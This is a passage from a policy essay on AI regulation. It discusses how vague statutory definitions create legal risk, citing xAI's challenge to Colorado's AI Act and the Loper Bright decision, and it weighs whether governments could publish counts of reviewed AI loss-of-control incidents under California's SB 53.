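Leaving too much to regulators carries legal risks. In its complaint challenging Colorado's AI Act, xAI argued that the law was vague partly because it left key terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" for the attorney general to define later, according to Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date*. At the federal level, Garcia warns that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision means Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.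 This overstates the change, because the Court accepted that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. But Congress should now grant that power explicitly rather than rely on judges to defer to an agency's reading. A sensible compromise would be to define the outcome in the statute and let regulators add examples and thresholds.

The government could publish counts of what companies and officials reviewed. The most useful figure would be the number of cases they examined and decided not to treat as loss of control, with the main reasons. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether a company that reported three incidents had examined only those three cases or had also rejected 300 others. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* notes that SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality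 may encourage companies to be frank, and totals would reveal much less than the reports. But with only a dozen companies, readers might guess which one had the incidents. They might also conclude that the company with the most incidents was the most dangerous, when it may just have had the best monitoring.
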